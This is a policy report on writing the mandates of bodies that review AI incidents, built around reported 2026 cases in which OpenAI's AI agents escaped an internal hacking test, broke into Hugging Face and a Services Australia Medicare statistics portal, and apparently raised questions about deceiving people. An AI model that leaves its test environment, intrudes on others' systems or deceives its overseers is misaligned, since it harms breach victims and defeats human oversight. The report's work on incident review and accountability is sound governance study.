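# Setting the scope of bodies that review AI incidents and catastrophic risks

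## What a mandate contains and which bodies need one

A mandate sets a body's purpose, scope, powers and duration. For a permanent committee or board, the mandate is usually a charter, the founding document issued by the authority that creates the body. For an inquiry into a single event, it is the terms of reference, which state the questions the inquiry must answer and its limits. A mandate can also be a statute or an agreement between a company and an outside investigator.

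This report is about the mandates of bodies that review incidents involving artificial intelligence or assess catastrophic risks from it. Catastrophic risks are risks of very large loss of life or damage, though each law or charter sets its own threshold. The wording of a mandate matters because even a body with able staff and full access to the evidence can miss what is important about an incident if its mandate keeps it from asking the right question, or from looking at the incident at all.

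### The Hugging Face incident

The running example is an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models, data and code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had alerted law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

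OpenAI ran its own review, with the security firm CrowdStrike among its advisers. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, which study how AI models misbehave. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). All three organizations published their findings on 26 August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation, which ABC News covered in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September.

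### The seven parts

**Purpose.** Jason Beer, a British barrister and authority on public inquiries, holds that an inquiry must establish what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and how to prevent a repeat. The Institute for Government, a think tank, sets out his list in *Public inquiries*, its guide to the British system. Assigning blame conflicts with preventing a repeat. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. They found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. The study covered reporting, but an engineer who is afraid to file a report will presumably also be reluctant to give evidence to an inquiry.

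Both aims came up at the September hearing. Hawley wanted developers to face product liability, while METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information so that others could learn. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the hearing closed without agreement on next steps. A hearing can leave its aim unsettled, but an investigator has to settle it beforehand, since witnesses will want to know what their testimony is for before they give it.

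**Subject matter.** This part of the mandate defines which systems, companies and events the body may examine, and over what period. The period is easy to overlook. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach, which a review limited to the days of the breach would have left out. A mandate with no boundaries invites scope drift, the gradual spread of a body's work beyond its intended purpose.

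A **trigger** is the circumstance that requires or permits a body to open a review. A concrete trigger lists events or measurable thresholds, such as a death or a set amount of damage. A broad one requires a judgement, such as whether an incident is significant. Without a trigger, a review happens when somebody influential wants one. METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI agreed to let them, but another company may refuse such a review.

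Investigators without set questions will tend to answer those with the most accessible evidence, which in an AI incident are about the sequence of events rather than training. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, with a deadline of 1 October. METR has its own list for independent investigators, which The Decoder summarizes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The first questions are factual and cover which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on. The harder ones are whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

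**Powers.** Most British public inquiries are statutory and can compel testimony and documents, while non-statutory ones depend on cooperation. The choice between the two can decide whether an inquiry works, but a government can correct a wrong choice midway, as ministers did when they gave statutory powers to the inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. The Institute for Government reports that statutory inquiries have on average taken twice as long as non-statutory ones. That may be partly because governments use them for the hardest cases, so it is weak evidence that compulsion itself slows an inquiry. A body without powers can only ask for cooperation, as Senator Chris Van Hollen did in September when he called on OpenAI's chief executive to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about the company's models.

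**Output.** The mandate should state what the body has to deliver, to whom, and whether the public will see it. Not every British inquiry has to make recommendations, but 54 inquiries made 3,175 between 1990 and 2024, or nearly 59 each. Recommendations may change little if nobody has to respond to them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, therefore recommends that developers draw up plans to fix what failed, that somebody check whether they carried them out, and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

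**Duration.** British inquiries have no fixed time limit. Completed inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average, and the longest took 13 years and three months. AI developers replace their leading models far faster, so a three-year inquiry might well describe systems no longer in use. METR acknowledges that the kind of full investigation it wants could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower first investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. A mandate can therefore set one date for an interim report and a later one for the analysis of causes.

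### Four kinds of body

The kind of body determines how much detail each of the seven parts needs and which parts the drafter should spend the most time on.

*Standing investigation boards* are permanent and take up case after case. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, which investigates transport accidents. In September 2026 it was investigating a cargo plane crash that had killed five people, according to ABC News. Nobody had to found a new body or negotiate new terms of reference first. But the drafters of a standing board's mandate have to write its trigger, the rule that determines which cases it takes, years ahead and for events they cannot foresee.

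*An inquiry into one event* is set up after the event has happened and a minister has judged it to be of public concern. The trigger has therefore been met before anyone begins to draft the mandate, and the terms of reference matter most. The Horizon inquiry is an example. The weakness of this form is that it is slow to start, because each inquiry needs a chair, terms of reference and staff before it can hear a witness. Britain's inquiry into undercover policing took five years from its announcement to its opening session.

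*Expert panels* assess risks before any incident occurs. The United Nations General Assembly created one in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Because no incident prompts its work, such a panel needs a timetable instead of a trigger. It also needs a definition of the risks it covers, or its members must spend their first months agreeing on one. It has less need for powers to compel evidence while it works from published research, but that changes when the evidence it needs is held by companies.

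*Committees and outside investigators that a company engages* work closest to the evidence. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw its review of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood to assess separately how the models had behaved. The reports came out 41 days after Hugging Face's first disclosure, which is faster than the shortest British public inquiry, a 45-day inquiry into the conduct of a minister. But the company under review helps write the mandate and can decide how far the investigators go. OpenAI announced in July that METR and Redwood would publish the terms of their engagement and the scope of their evaluation along with their findings. This lets readers see the limits of the investigation, though the company still influences them. GovAI judged that the voluntary investigations that followed this and other recent incidents produced concrete lessons,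 but that their limited scope left important questions open.

### Reporting, reviewing and emergency powers

A mandate has to distinguish between a developer's duty to report an incident, an authority's decision to review it, and a government's power to order emergency action. Discussions of AI incidents often conflate the three.

A developer fulfils a reporting duty once an authority receives its account of what happened, and little may happen after that. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of the Hugging Face incident, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. In California, officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. American federal policy has since moved towards more reporting. In October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal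 agencies published voluntary guidance that opens channels for sharing incidents and near misses (events that caused no serious harm but easily could have). Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, welcomes these steps, but he describes the root-cause analysis that the guidance asks for as part of the developer's own response to an incident.

Whether to review is a separate decision that belongs to whoever holds the convening power, the authority to open a review. An agency can receive a hundred reports without having that authority. A review can also begin without a reporting duty. Hawley, for example, opened his investigation seven weeks after OpenAI's public announcement.

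Emergency powers exist to stop ongoing harm. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, for example, deals with all three matters in separate subsections. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Lieu cited the incident as a reason for urgency, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

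Those companies would have to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determined that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to act, including by shutting the system down. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stand in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

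A further subsection would let the Secretary issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and conduct investigations, but the bill leaves out most parts of a mandate to review incidents. No event would require the Secretary to investigate, and the bill doesn't set questions for an investigation to answer. The only incident report it requires from the Secretary goes to Congress after an emergency order. That report must cover the determination behind the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned, but need not cover the cause of the incident.

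There are good reasons to keep an emergency power away from a review body. An official deciding on a shutdown has hours and partial facts. Reviewers need weeks, and they may have to conclude that the official was wrong, which is awkward if they work for the same office. Combining the two roles may also lose political support for the reviews. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy objects to any government holding the kill switch and wants the companies to hold it instead. Someone who shares that view could still vote for independent reviews if they came without the emergency power. The bill was still in committee on 26 November 2026.

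The bill's emergency provisions would still help reviewers in one way, because a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry. But that duty arises only from an order, so if an incident ends before the Secretary issues one, the bill does not require the company to keep this evidence.

### Two ways to get the scope wrong

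The same bill contains two drafting errors that recur in mandates of every kind. One is a scope so narrow that it excludes the important case. An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) presents this clause alongside the breach that prompted the bill, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the breach was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was one test that went wrong.

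The exclusion makes some sense, because developers run such tests to provoke bad behavior and might run fewer of them if every bad result counted as an incident. But the clause doesn't distinguish between a bad result that stays inside the test and one that reaches somebody else's computers.

The other error is a scope so vague that nobody can tell what the body must do. Covered incidents also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include an assistant that misunderstands a request and books the wrong flight. One of the bill's examples is a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", but the bill does not define that phrase. Such vagueness gives an official room to act under an emergency power, but it makes a review mandate easier to avoid.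 A body with too few staff can decline almost any case by saying the stakes were not high enough, and a company can dispute almost any request for documents on the same ground.

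## Choosing the legal basis and who can open a review

Even a well-worded mandate is of little use if people who dislike a review can cancel it. A drafter therefore has to settle whose authority the body rests on and who can open a review before writing any questions.

### Four legal bases

| Basis | Who can rewrite or end it | Power to compel evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Yes, if the legislature grants it | Often years, plus time to appoint members |
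| Executive order | The current President or a later one | Only what existing statutes already allow | Months |
| Ministerial decision | The minister, within any statutory limits | Yes, where a general inquiries law provides it | Days to announce, months or years to the first hearing |
| Company charter or contract | The company's board, or both parties to a contract | Only over the company's own staff and records | Days or weeks |

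Most of the delay with a statute comes from getting it passed. A draft bill that the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) published in July would give the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but the 90 days would start only once the bill became law. An executive order doesn't need a vote in Congress, but it cannot create a new subpoena power, and the next President can revoke it by signing another order.

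Britain's statutory inquiries avoid part of this trade-off. Their power to compel witnesses comes from a general law that Parliament passed in 2005, so a minister can set one up without asking for another vote. A country that expects serious AI incidents could also legislate these powers in advance and leave only the choice of case for later. But the minister writes the terms of reference, can change them after consulting the chair, and can end the inquiry early. This control is more worrying when the inquiry concerns the minister's own department than when it concerns a private company.

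A company's board can adopt a charter at a single meeting and order its employees to cooperate, but it cannot order anyone else who holds evidence, such as the victim of a breach, to do so.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States used an executive order to address a closely related problem. In May 2021 the White House issued Executive Order 14028, which directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish a Cyber Safety Review Board to review significant cyber incidents and how government agencies responded to them. Its members would come from the Defense Department, the Justice Department, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and private security and software companies.

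The order relied on an older law that lets the Secretary create advisory committees, so the board could ask for evidence but not demand it. DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) states that the board would work "in an advisory capacity only".

The board's members could not open a review themselves. The President and the Secretary held that power, and in October 2021 the Secretary also delegated it to the director of CISA, according to CISA's *CSRB FAQs* (2024). The Secretary had to convene the board if an incident was serious enough for the government to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team that runs the federal response.

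The order also required the board to begin by reviewing the events that had led the government to form such a group in December 2020, namely the SolarWinds intrusion. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in a software update and used it to enter federal agencies. The board had 90 days from its establishment to deliver recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chartered it on 21 September 2021, so the deadline was around 20 December.

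The department did not announce the board until February 2022, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds. Security Magazine's *DHS launches first Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that the board's first review would instead draw lessons from a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, that became public in December 2021.

The change was a political choice, and the drafting is hard to blame, since the order identified one case and set a deadline. But the legal basis made the change easy. An executive order is a President's instruction to the President's own officials, so if they do something else with the President's consent, nobody outside the executive branch can do much about it.

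There was a reasonable case for reviewing Log4j. At the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, later called it an obvious subject for an in-depth review. But the change, intentionally or not, spared the government a review of a breach of its own agencies. That would not be apparent from a count of completed tasks, such as the one by GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. In March 2024 GAO rated six of the order's seven requirements for the board fully complete and the other partly complete.

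After Log4j, the board reviewed Lapsus$, a criminal group that extorted well-known companies. Miller told the senators that his members had more doubts about this choice, because the report strayed into similar attacks by others and repeated existing advice. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, thought the board should stick to specific incidents. He argued that other bodies already study trends and groups of attackers, but few can work out why a particular system failed.

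In this case the mandate was at fault. The order let the Secretary open a review whenever the Secretary deemed it necessary, and it asked the board to complete its first review before proposing "thresholds and criteria" for which incidents deserved one. Nearly three years after the order, both Miller and Herr were still asking for clear, public criteria.

CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* page lists the release of the board's third report, which covered the summer 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. The report harshly criticized Microsoft's security culture. This is the best evidence for using an executive order as the legal basis, since a part-time board without subpoena power still criticized one of the government's largest software suppliers. But it is only one case, and a company with less to lose from a quarrel with the government might have refused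 to cooperate.

The board's rules gave its findings some protection. CISA's *CSRB Charter* (2023) required a majority vote of the members to submit a report, and it required the Secretary to pass the report to the President unaltered. These rules did not protect a review that somebody stopped before the report was finished.

In January 2025, just after the change of administration, the acting Secretary ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The board was reviewing Salt Typhoon at the time, a Chinese campaign of intrusions into American telecommunications companies, and lost its members before it could publish a report.

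The decision was political and affected other bodies too, but the board's mandate had no safeguards against it. The Secretary decided every two years whether to extend the board's life, and the order did not protect members from removal and set a deadline only for the first review. A statute could have required the department to fill empty seats and finish any review already open. A new administration could still have replaced the members, but it would have needed Congress to change the law before abandoning the work.

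### The 2023 proposal and the power to convene

DHS had seen some of these weaknesses and asked Congress to put the board into law. CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* contains the text that the department proposed in 2023. It offers three ways to open a review:

- The President can direct one at any time.
- The Secretary can decide that one is necessary, including after a significant cyber incident.
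- The board can open one itself by a two-thirds vote.

The vote was new and would have let the board take a case that neither the President nor the Secretary wanted, but it would have been difficult to use. The board could have up to 20 members, split almost evenly between federal officials and outsiders. On a full board, a two-thirds majority is 14 votes, so even all ten outsiders together would need four federal officials to join them. The bill also reserves at least seven seats for named parts of the government, such as the FBI and the Defense Department. Seven votes would be enough to block a review, so an administration could stop one if its officials voted together.

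The executive order required the Secretary to convene the board when the government formed a coordination group, the one circumstance in which a review was compulsory. The proposed bill dropped this requirement and mentions a significant incident only as an example of when the Secretary might choose to convene the board. It would have let the board vote to open a review, but the board could rarely have won that vote. A better draft would have kept the requirement along with the vote, and might have let a simple majority, or a smaller group of members from outside government, open a review.

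If the threshold for opening a review is low, a board may open more reviews than its staff can finish. The drafter can address this by capping the number of reviews open at once.

**Subpoenas.** The proposal would have let the board subpoena evidence, but only after the chair had asked for it and found the response deficient. Two-thirds of the federal members who voted would then have had to approve the subpoena, and members from outside government would have taken no part in the decision. If the recipient refused to comply, the Attorney General could have gone to court, which could have punished the refusal as contempt.

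The bill exempts government bodies from these subpoenas, even though the board was also supposed to review how agencies had responded to incidents. The board could have forced a software company to hand over its emails, but not the agency that bought the software.

The three witnesses at the Senate hearing disagreed about whether the board should have subpoena power. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, said the existing board should not get it because its 15 members all had other jobs, and an executive who helped subpoena a competitor would seem to be seeking an advantage. She wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators, which could have subpoena power. Miller thought the request was premature because CISA was still writing the rules on which incidents companies must report. He also worried that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperation with industry.

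Herr disagreed with Miller on both points. He said a reporting rule provides only a basic description of an incident, while an investigation provides the details. He also pointed out that a subpoena from a body that cannot punish anyone is different from one that comes with a prosecution or a regulator's order. His argument seems stronger for AI incidents. A company can truthfully report that its agents left a test environment without handing over the training records that might explain why.

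**Conflicts of interest.** Excluding the outside members from subpoena votes would address only part of the problem Wheeler raised. CISA explains that private members of the existing board served in a personal capacity and had to file financial disclosures. The proposal would also bar them from cases in which their employer had a financial interest. But Herr warned that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems it investigated. He preferred a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside. An AI board would need this arrangement even more, because few people have worked on the most advanced models, and most of those people have worked for the companies that build them.

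**Protection for evidence.** The bill would have exempted evidence that companies volunteered from freedom of information requests, and regulators could not have used it on its own to take action against them. Evidence obtained by subpoena would not have had these protections, so companies would have had a reason to cooperate before a subpoena arrived. This is a sensible way to encourage candor, but it has a gap when the incident involves AI. Prosecutors could have used information from volunteered evidence against anyone suspected of committing the incident, as long as they did not disclose the submission itself. The drafters presumably had outside hackers in mind. If a developer's own AI agents carried out the intrusion, the developer might count as a suspect, and its lawyers would probably advise it to volunteer less. An AI version of the clause should make clear when the exception covers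 the developer.

Congress did not enact the proposal, so when the new administration arrived in January 2025 the board still depended on the executive order.

### Two bills from 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 revived the idea of a statutory board. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) and ExecutiveGov describe the bill's provisions. On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov cover.

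| Clause | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Location | An independent federal body that coordinates with the Secretary of Commerce | Inside CISA |
| Independence | Five members whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, for five-year terms, with at most three from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest, with regular oversight by Congress |
| Subpoena | Yes | None reported, though the bill has rules on access to information |
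| Subject matter | Major cyber incidents, including hacks by AI agents, that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure; near misses; systemic weaknesses; failures of regulatory oversight | Significant cyber incidents affecting American organizations, including attacks linked to AI or cyberterrorism |
| Selection criteria | None reported | Published criteria |
| Vote needed to begin | None reported | A majority of the board |
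| Fault and liability | The board assigns neither | The board assigns neither |

Both bills favor learning over accountability and keep the board out of regulation and enforcement. They differ on most other points, with complementary strengths and weaknesses.

Markey's bill better addresses what happened in January 2025. Its five-year terms outlast a presidential term, and its limit on party membership prevents a President from filling every seat with allies. But the terms protect members only if the President cannot remove them early, and a President who dislikes the board can decline to nominate anyone. The drafter could guard against empty seats by letting members stay until their successors take office.

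The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its board inside CISA, the agency that helps defend federal networks. That would bring investigators close to CISA's technical experts and incident reports. But CISA often helps respond to major intrusions, so a board there would have to judge its host's performance. Markey's board could investigate failures of federal oversight from outside, and its mandate expressly includes them.

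The ROOT CAUSE Act improves on earlier texts in its rules for opening a review. Published criteria address the main complaint about the choice of Lapsus$, because outsiders could compare each case with the list. They could also ask why the board had passed over a case that seemed to qualify, but for that to work, the board would have to publish its refusals with reasons. That duty is worth adding to any mandate of this kind.

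The majority vote is harder to judge. The 2023 proposal allowed a vote to start a review when the President and the Secretary would not, whereas the ROOT CAUSE Act requires a vote before any investigation. This requirement protects companies from a chair acting out of personal hostility, but it also allows a majority to turn down a case that meets every published criterion. The board's membership therefore matters as much as the size of the majority. If Markey's board also decided by simple majority, the three members from one party could open or refuse a review on their own. Making reviews automatic for the gravest incidents, and requiring a vote only for the rest, could limit this.

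Markey's bill also covers more cases. It includes incidents that the people involved "narrowly averted" and would set up a voluntary, anonymized system for reporting near misses. A board that waits for serious harm would learn nothing from an escape that somebody stopped in time. The subpoena matters more after a near miss, because there may be no victim with its own records, and the developer may hold all the evidence.

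Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the Congress ends in early January 2027, and a member of the next Congress would have to reintroduce them. Their text could also change, so a drafter can borrow from both bills but can't rely on either as law.

The politics will also change when Democrats take control of the House in January, as Broadband Breakfast reported. They have signaled that they intend to investigate AI companies and push for new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*), while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. That may improve the chances in the House of a board with subpoena power. The board would still need the Senate's approval and, unless Congress could override a veto, President Trump's signature. The ROOT CAUSE Act may be the easier starting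 point because it already has a sponsor from each party (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*).

### When the company owns the charter

Until Congress passes a law, most reviews of AI incidents will rest on a company's charter or on a contract with the company. The advantages of such reviews are speed and access. METR and Redwood reported on the Hugging Face breach within weeks, while DHS took about nine months after an executive order just to seat a board. A company committee also knows whom to ask and can see confidential records on its first day. When an incident could recur within a week, a quick but partial review is more useful than a thorough one that starts the following year.

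A committee can also have authority inside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can hold back a model's release. A federal board that only makes recommendations could not do that, and neither of the 2026 bills would give its board that power.

The objection is that the company has a financial and legal interest in the answer. Johnson notes that AI companies control the scope, terms and time frames of their work with outside researchers such as METR and Redwood. Even an honest investigator can give a misleading account if the agreed scope leaves out the most damaging records. Wheeler made a similar point about cybersecurity, where many of the most important incident reports are published by companies, vetted by their lawyers, and sometimes later removed from the web. Days after an accident on an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9, she said she would not want Boeing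 alone to write the official history of the accident.

Even an outside body that can open its own reviews depends on a reporting duty, because it cannot start a review until it knows of the incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox.

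A company can also change its charter whenever its board agrees. When OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would oversee. He left that September, which made the committee more independent, but the board could have reduced its independence just as quickly.

An outside party can make such a reversal harder. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight part of their agreements with OpenAI over its new corporate structure. If the company weakened the committee, it might have to answer to both states. A contract with an outside investigator can offer similar but more limited protection if it bars the company from narrowing the scope on its own and lets the investigator publish without the company's approval.

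Company reviews and a public board can work together. The company could establish the basic facts in the first weeks, and the board could then decide whether the company's account was good enough. The 2023 proposal handled evidence in this order, with a request first and a subpoena only if the response was deficient. For this to work, the company would have to preserve its logs and model weights from the day it discovered the incident, whether or not the board had decided to take the case.

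## Writing the questions and the limits

Once somebody has the authority to open a review, the drafter has to turn its subject into questions that investigators can answer. British law offers a useful minimum. Section 5 of the Inquiries Act, *Setting-up date and terms of reference* (2005), defines terms of reference as:

- the matters to which the inquiry relates
- any particular matters on which the panel must determine the facts
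- whether the panel is to make recommendations
- any other matters of scope that the minister chooses to specify

The second and fourth items are optional, so a minister could comply by naming a subject and adding a sentence about recommendations. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the amount of detail varies. The terms for the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients, were fuller than those for the inquiry into Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civilians in Northern Ireland.

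Vague or narrow terms of reference matter because another rule in the same section lets a panel use its powers only within those terms. If the terms cover "the conduct of AI agents during the test", a developer could object to a demand for training records because training is outside the terms, and the panel would have to win that argument before it saw the records.

The minister must also set the terms before the inquiry formally begins, and the panel cannot consider evidence until it does. The drafter therefore writes the questions when least is known about the answers. Consultation can help. The Act obliges the minister to consult only the chair, but Chris Leslie, a junior minister, told the committee examining the bill that ministers would generally consult others too. He wanted terms that were "workable and supported at the outset", as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 5* (2005) records.

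For example, the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating deaths of mental health patients in Essex, consulted on its terms of reference. According to its *Terms of Reference FAQs*, the chair considered 61 responses before proposing terms to the minister. She later published a statement explaining how the terms had changed and why. After an AI incident, the people to consult would include the developer's engineers, because they know which records exist and can point out a question that no one could answer from the logs. Publishing the responses would let outsiders see how much of the developer's advice the drafter took.

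### Setting the limits

The breach of the Services Australia portal, which holds Medicare statistics, is a good case for working through the limits. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Parliament in November.

| Date (Canberra time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent breaks into the portal |
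| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and senior cyber and AI safety officials learn of the breach |

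A review limited to "the breach" would cover a single morning and miss the 12 weeks between the break-in and the email, when most of what angered the government happened. The review period may also need to start earlier. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said in October that the company was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. A drafter could start the period at the first known sign of similar behavior and end it when everyone affected has been told. A longer period means more records to read, so the terms might set a short period for detailed reconstruction and a longer one for related events.

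The timeline also shows why the terms should cover more than one organization. OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the breach, and the news then took nine days to pass through the Australian government. A review limited to either organization would miss the other's delay. Terms that describe organizations by role, such as anyone who built, ran, hosted or was harmed by the system, would also cover a contractor who was unknown when the review began.

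Terms written for AI also need to specify which stages of a model's life investigators may examine, and it is simpler to name all four: training, evaluation, internal use and release. The agent in the Medicare breach belonged to an unreleased model, so terms covering "AI products on the market" would have excluded it. Terms covering only training or only evaluation could also have excluded it, depending on how the activity was labelled. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying that the activity took place during an internal evaluation, while UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* places it during training.

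The drafter must decide whether the body should only find facts or also make recommendations. A British panel under the Inquiries Act 2005 may recommend changes even if its terms don't ask for any, so a minister can't block unwelcome advice by not requesting it. A body outside that Act may lack this power, so its terms should grant it. Finding facts alone is quicker and may suit a first report. Making recommendations without finding facts is riskier, because a proposed rule may address a problem that did not cause the incident.

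Section 2 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* offers a compromise between learning and blame. A panel cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it need not hold back a finding because others might infer liability from it. The mandate of an AI review body should include both rules. If it included only the first, a company's lawyers could use that rule to challenge any finding that made the company look careless.

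According to the explanatory notes, a minister may set a reporting date or indicate how urgent the work is. A date is better because it makes clear whether the report is late. But a fixed date can reward a company for handing over its records late. The terms could address this by letting the body extend the deadline by the length of the delay and requiring it to publish a list of outstanding requests.

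Besides promising publication, the terms should specify who releases the report, how soon after delivery, and who may remove passages and on what grounds. In a report on an AI incident, it is reasonable to remove details that would help someone repeat an attack. The terms can rule out removing passages to spare the company or the government embarrassment, which is not a good reason.

### The Australian rapid review

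Australia's government published terms of reference for a review on 24 September, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) leads the review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* set the objective of deciding whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing arrangements are fit for preparing for, and responding to, a cyber incident involving AI. The review is to inform recommendations in five areas:

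- **Reporting requirements** for AI-driven cyber incidents, vulnerabilities that AI identifies, and AI safety incidents related to cybersecurity, including thresholds and reporting pathways.
- **Government coordination**, including who is responsible for what and how agencies share information and escalate an incident.
- **Duties of AI companies** to notify the government, share information and cooperate during an incident.
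- **Deterrence**, including whether current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement are sufficient.
- **Stronger government networks and systems** that can withstand AI vulnerabilities.

These are sensible subjects for a government that plans to legislate, but OpenAI's conduct is not among them. The department describes its task as a review of "Australian Government preparedness and response to the incident". The areas on companies and penalties concern what the law should require. No area covers why the agent broke in, why OpenAI didn't find out until August, or why it took another four weeks to send an email.

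One argument for this focus is that a department can question other departments quickly but may struggle to get training records from a company in San Francisco. The government also had other work under way. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese announced a forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to find out more about the breach and which other government systems it had affected.

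But ministers described a wider job than the published terms did. According to ITPro, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that a taskforce would examine whether anyone had broken the law. Under its published terms, the review considers whether current offences are adequate. These questions are different because an offence can be well drafted even if nobody committed it here, and a clear breach can show that the penalty is too low. If another team is investigating whether anyone broke the law, the terms should name that team so that witnesses know who might use their evidence against them.

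The published terms also leave out several of the limits discussed above. They set no deadline, although the review is called rapid, and they don't specify the period it covers. They list no powers for the reviewers to obtain evidence and include no commitment to publish the findings. Readers therefore can't tell when the work is late or whether a report will be published.

The choice of reviewers is also awkward. Services Australia is one of four bodies working with PM&C on the review, along with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Signals Directorate and the Australian AI Safety Institute. The review would be difficult without the agency's knowledge of its own systems. But the agency's staff overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half, and the handling of that email is part of the government's response. The terms could have made the agency a witness, or at least kept it from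 drafting the findings about itself.

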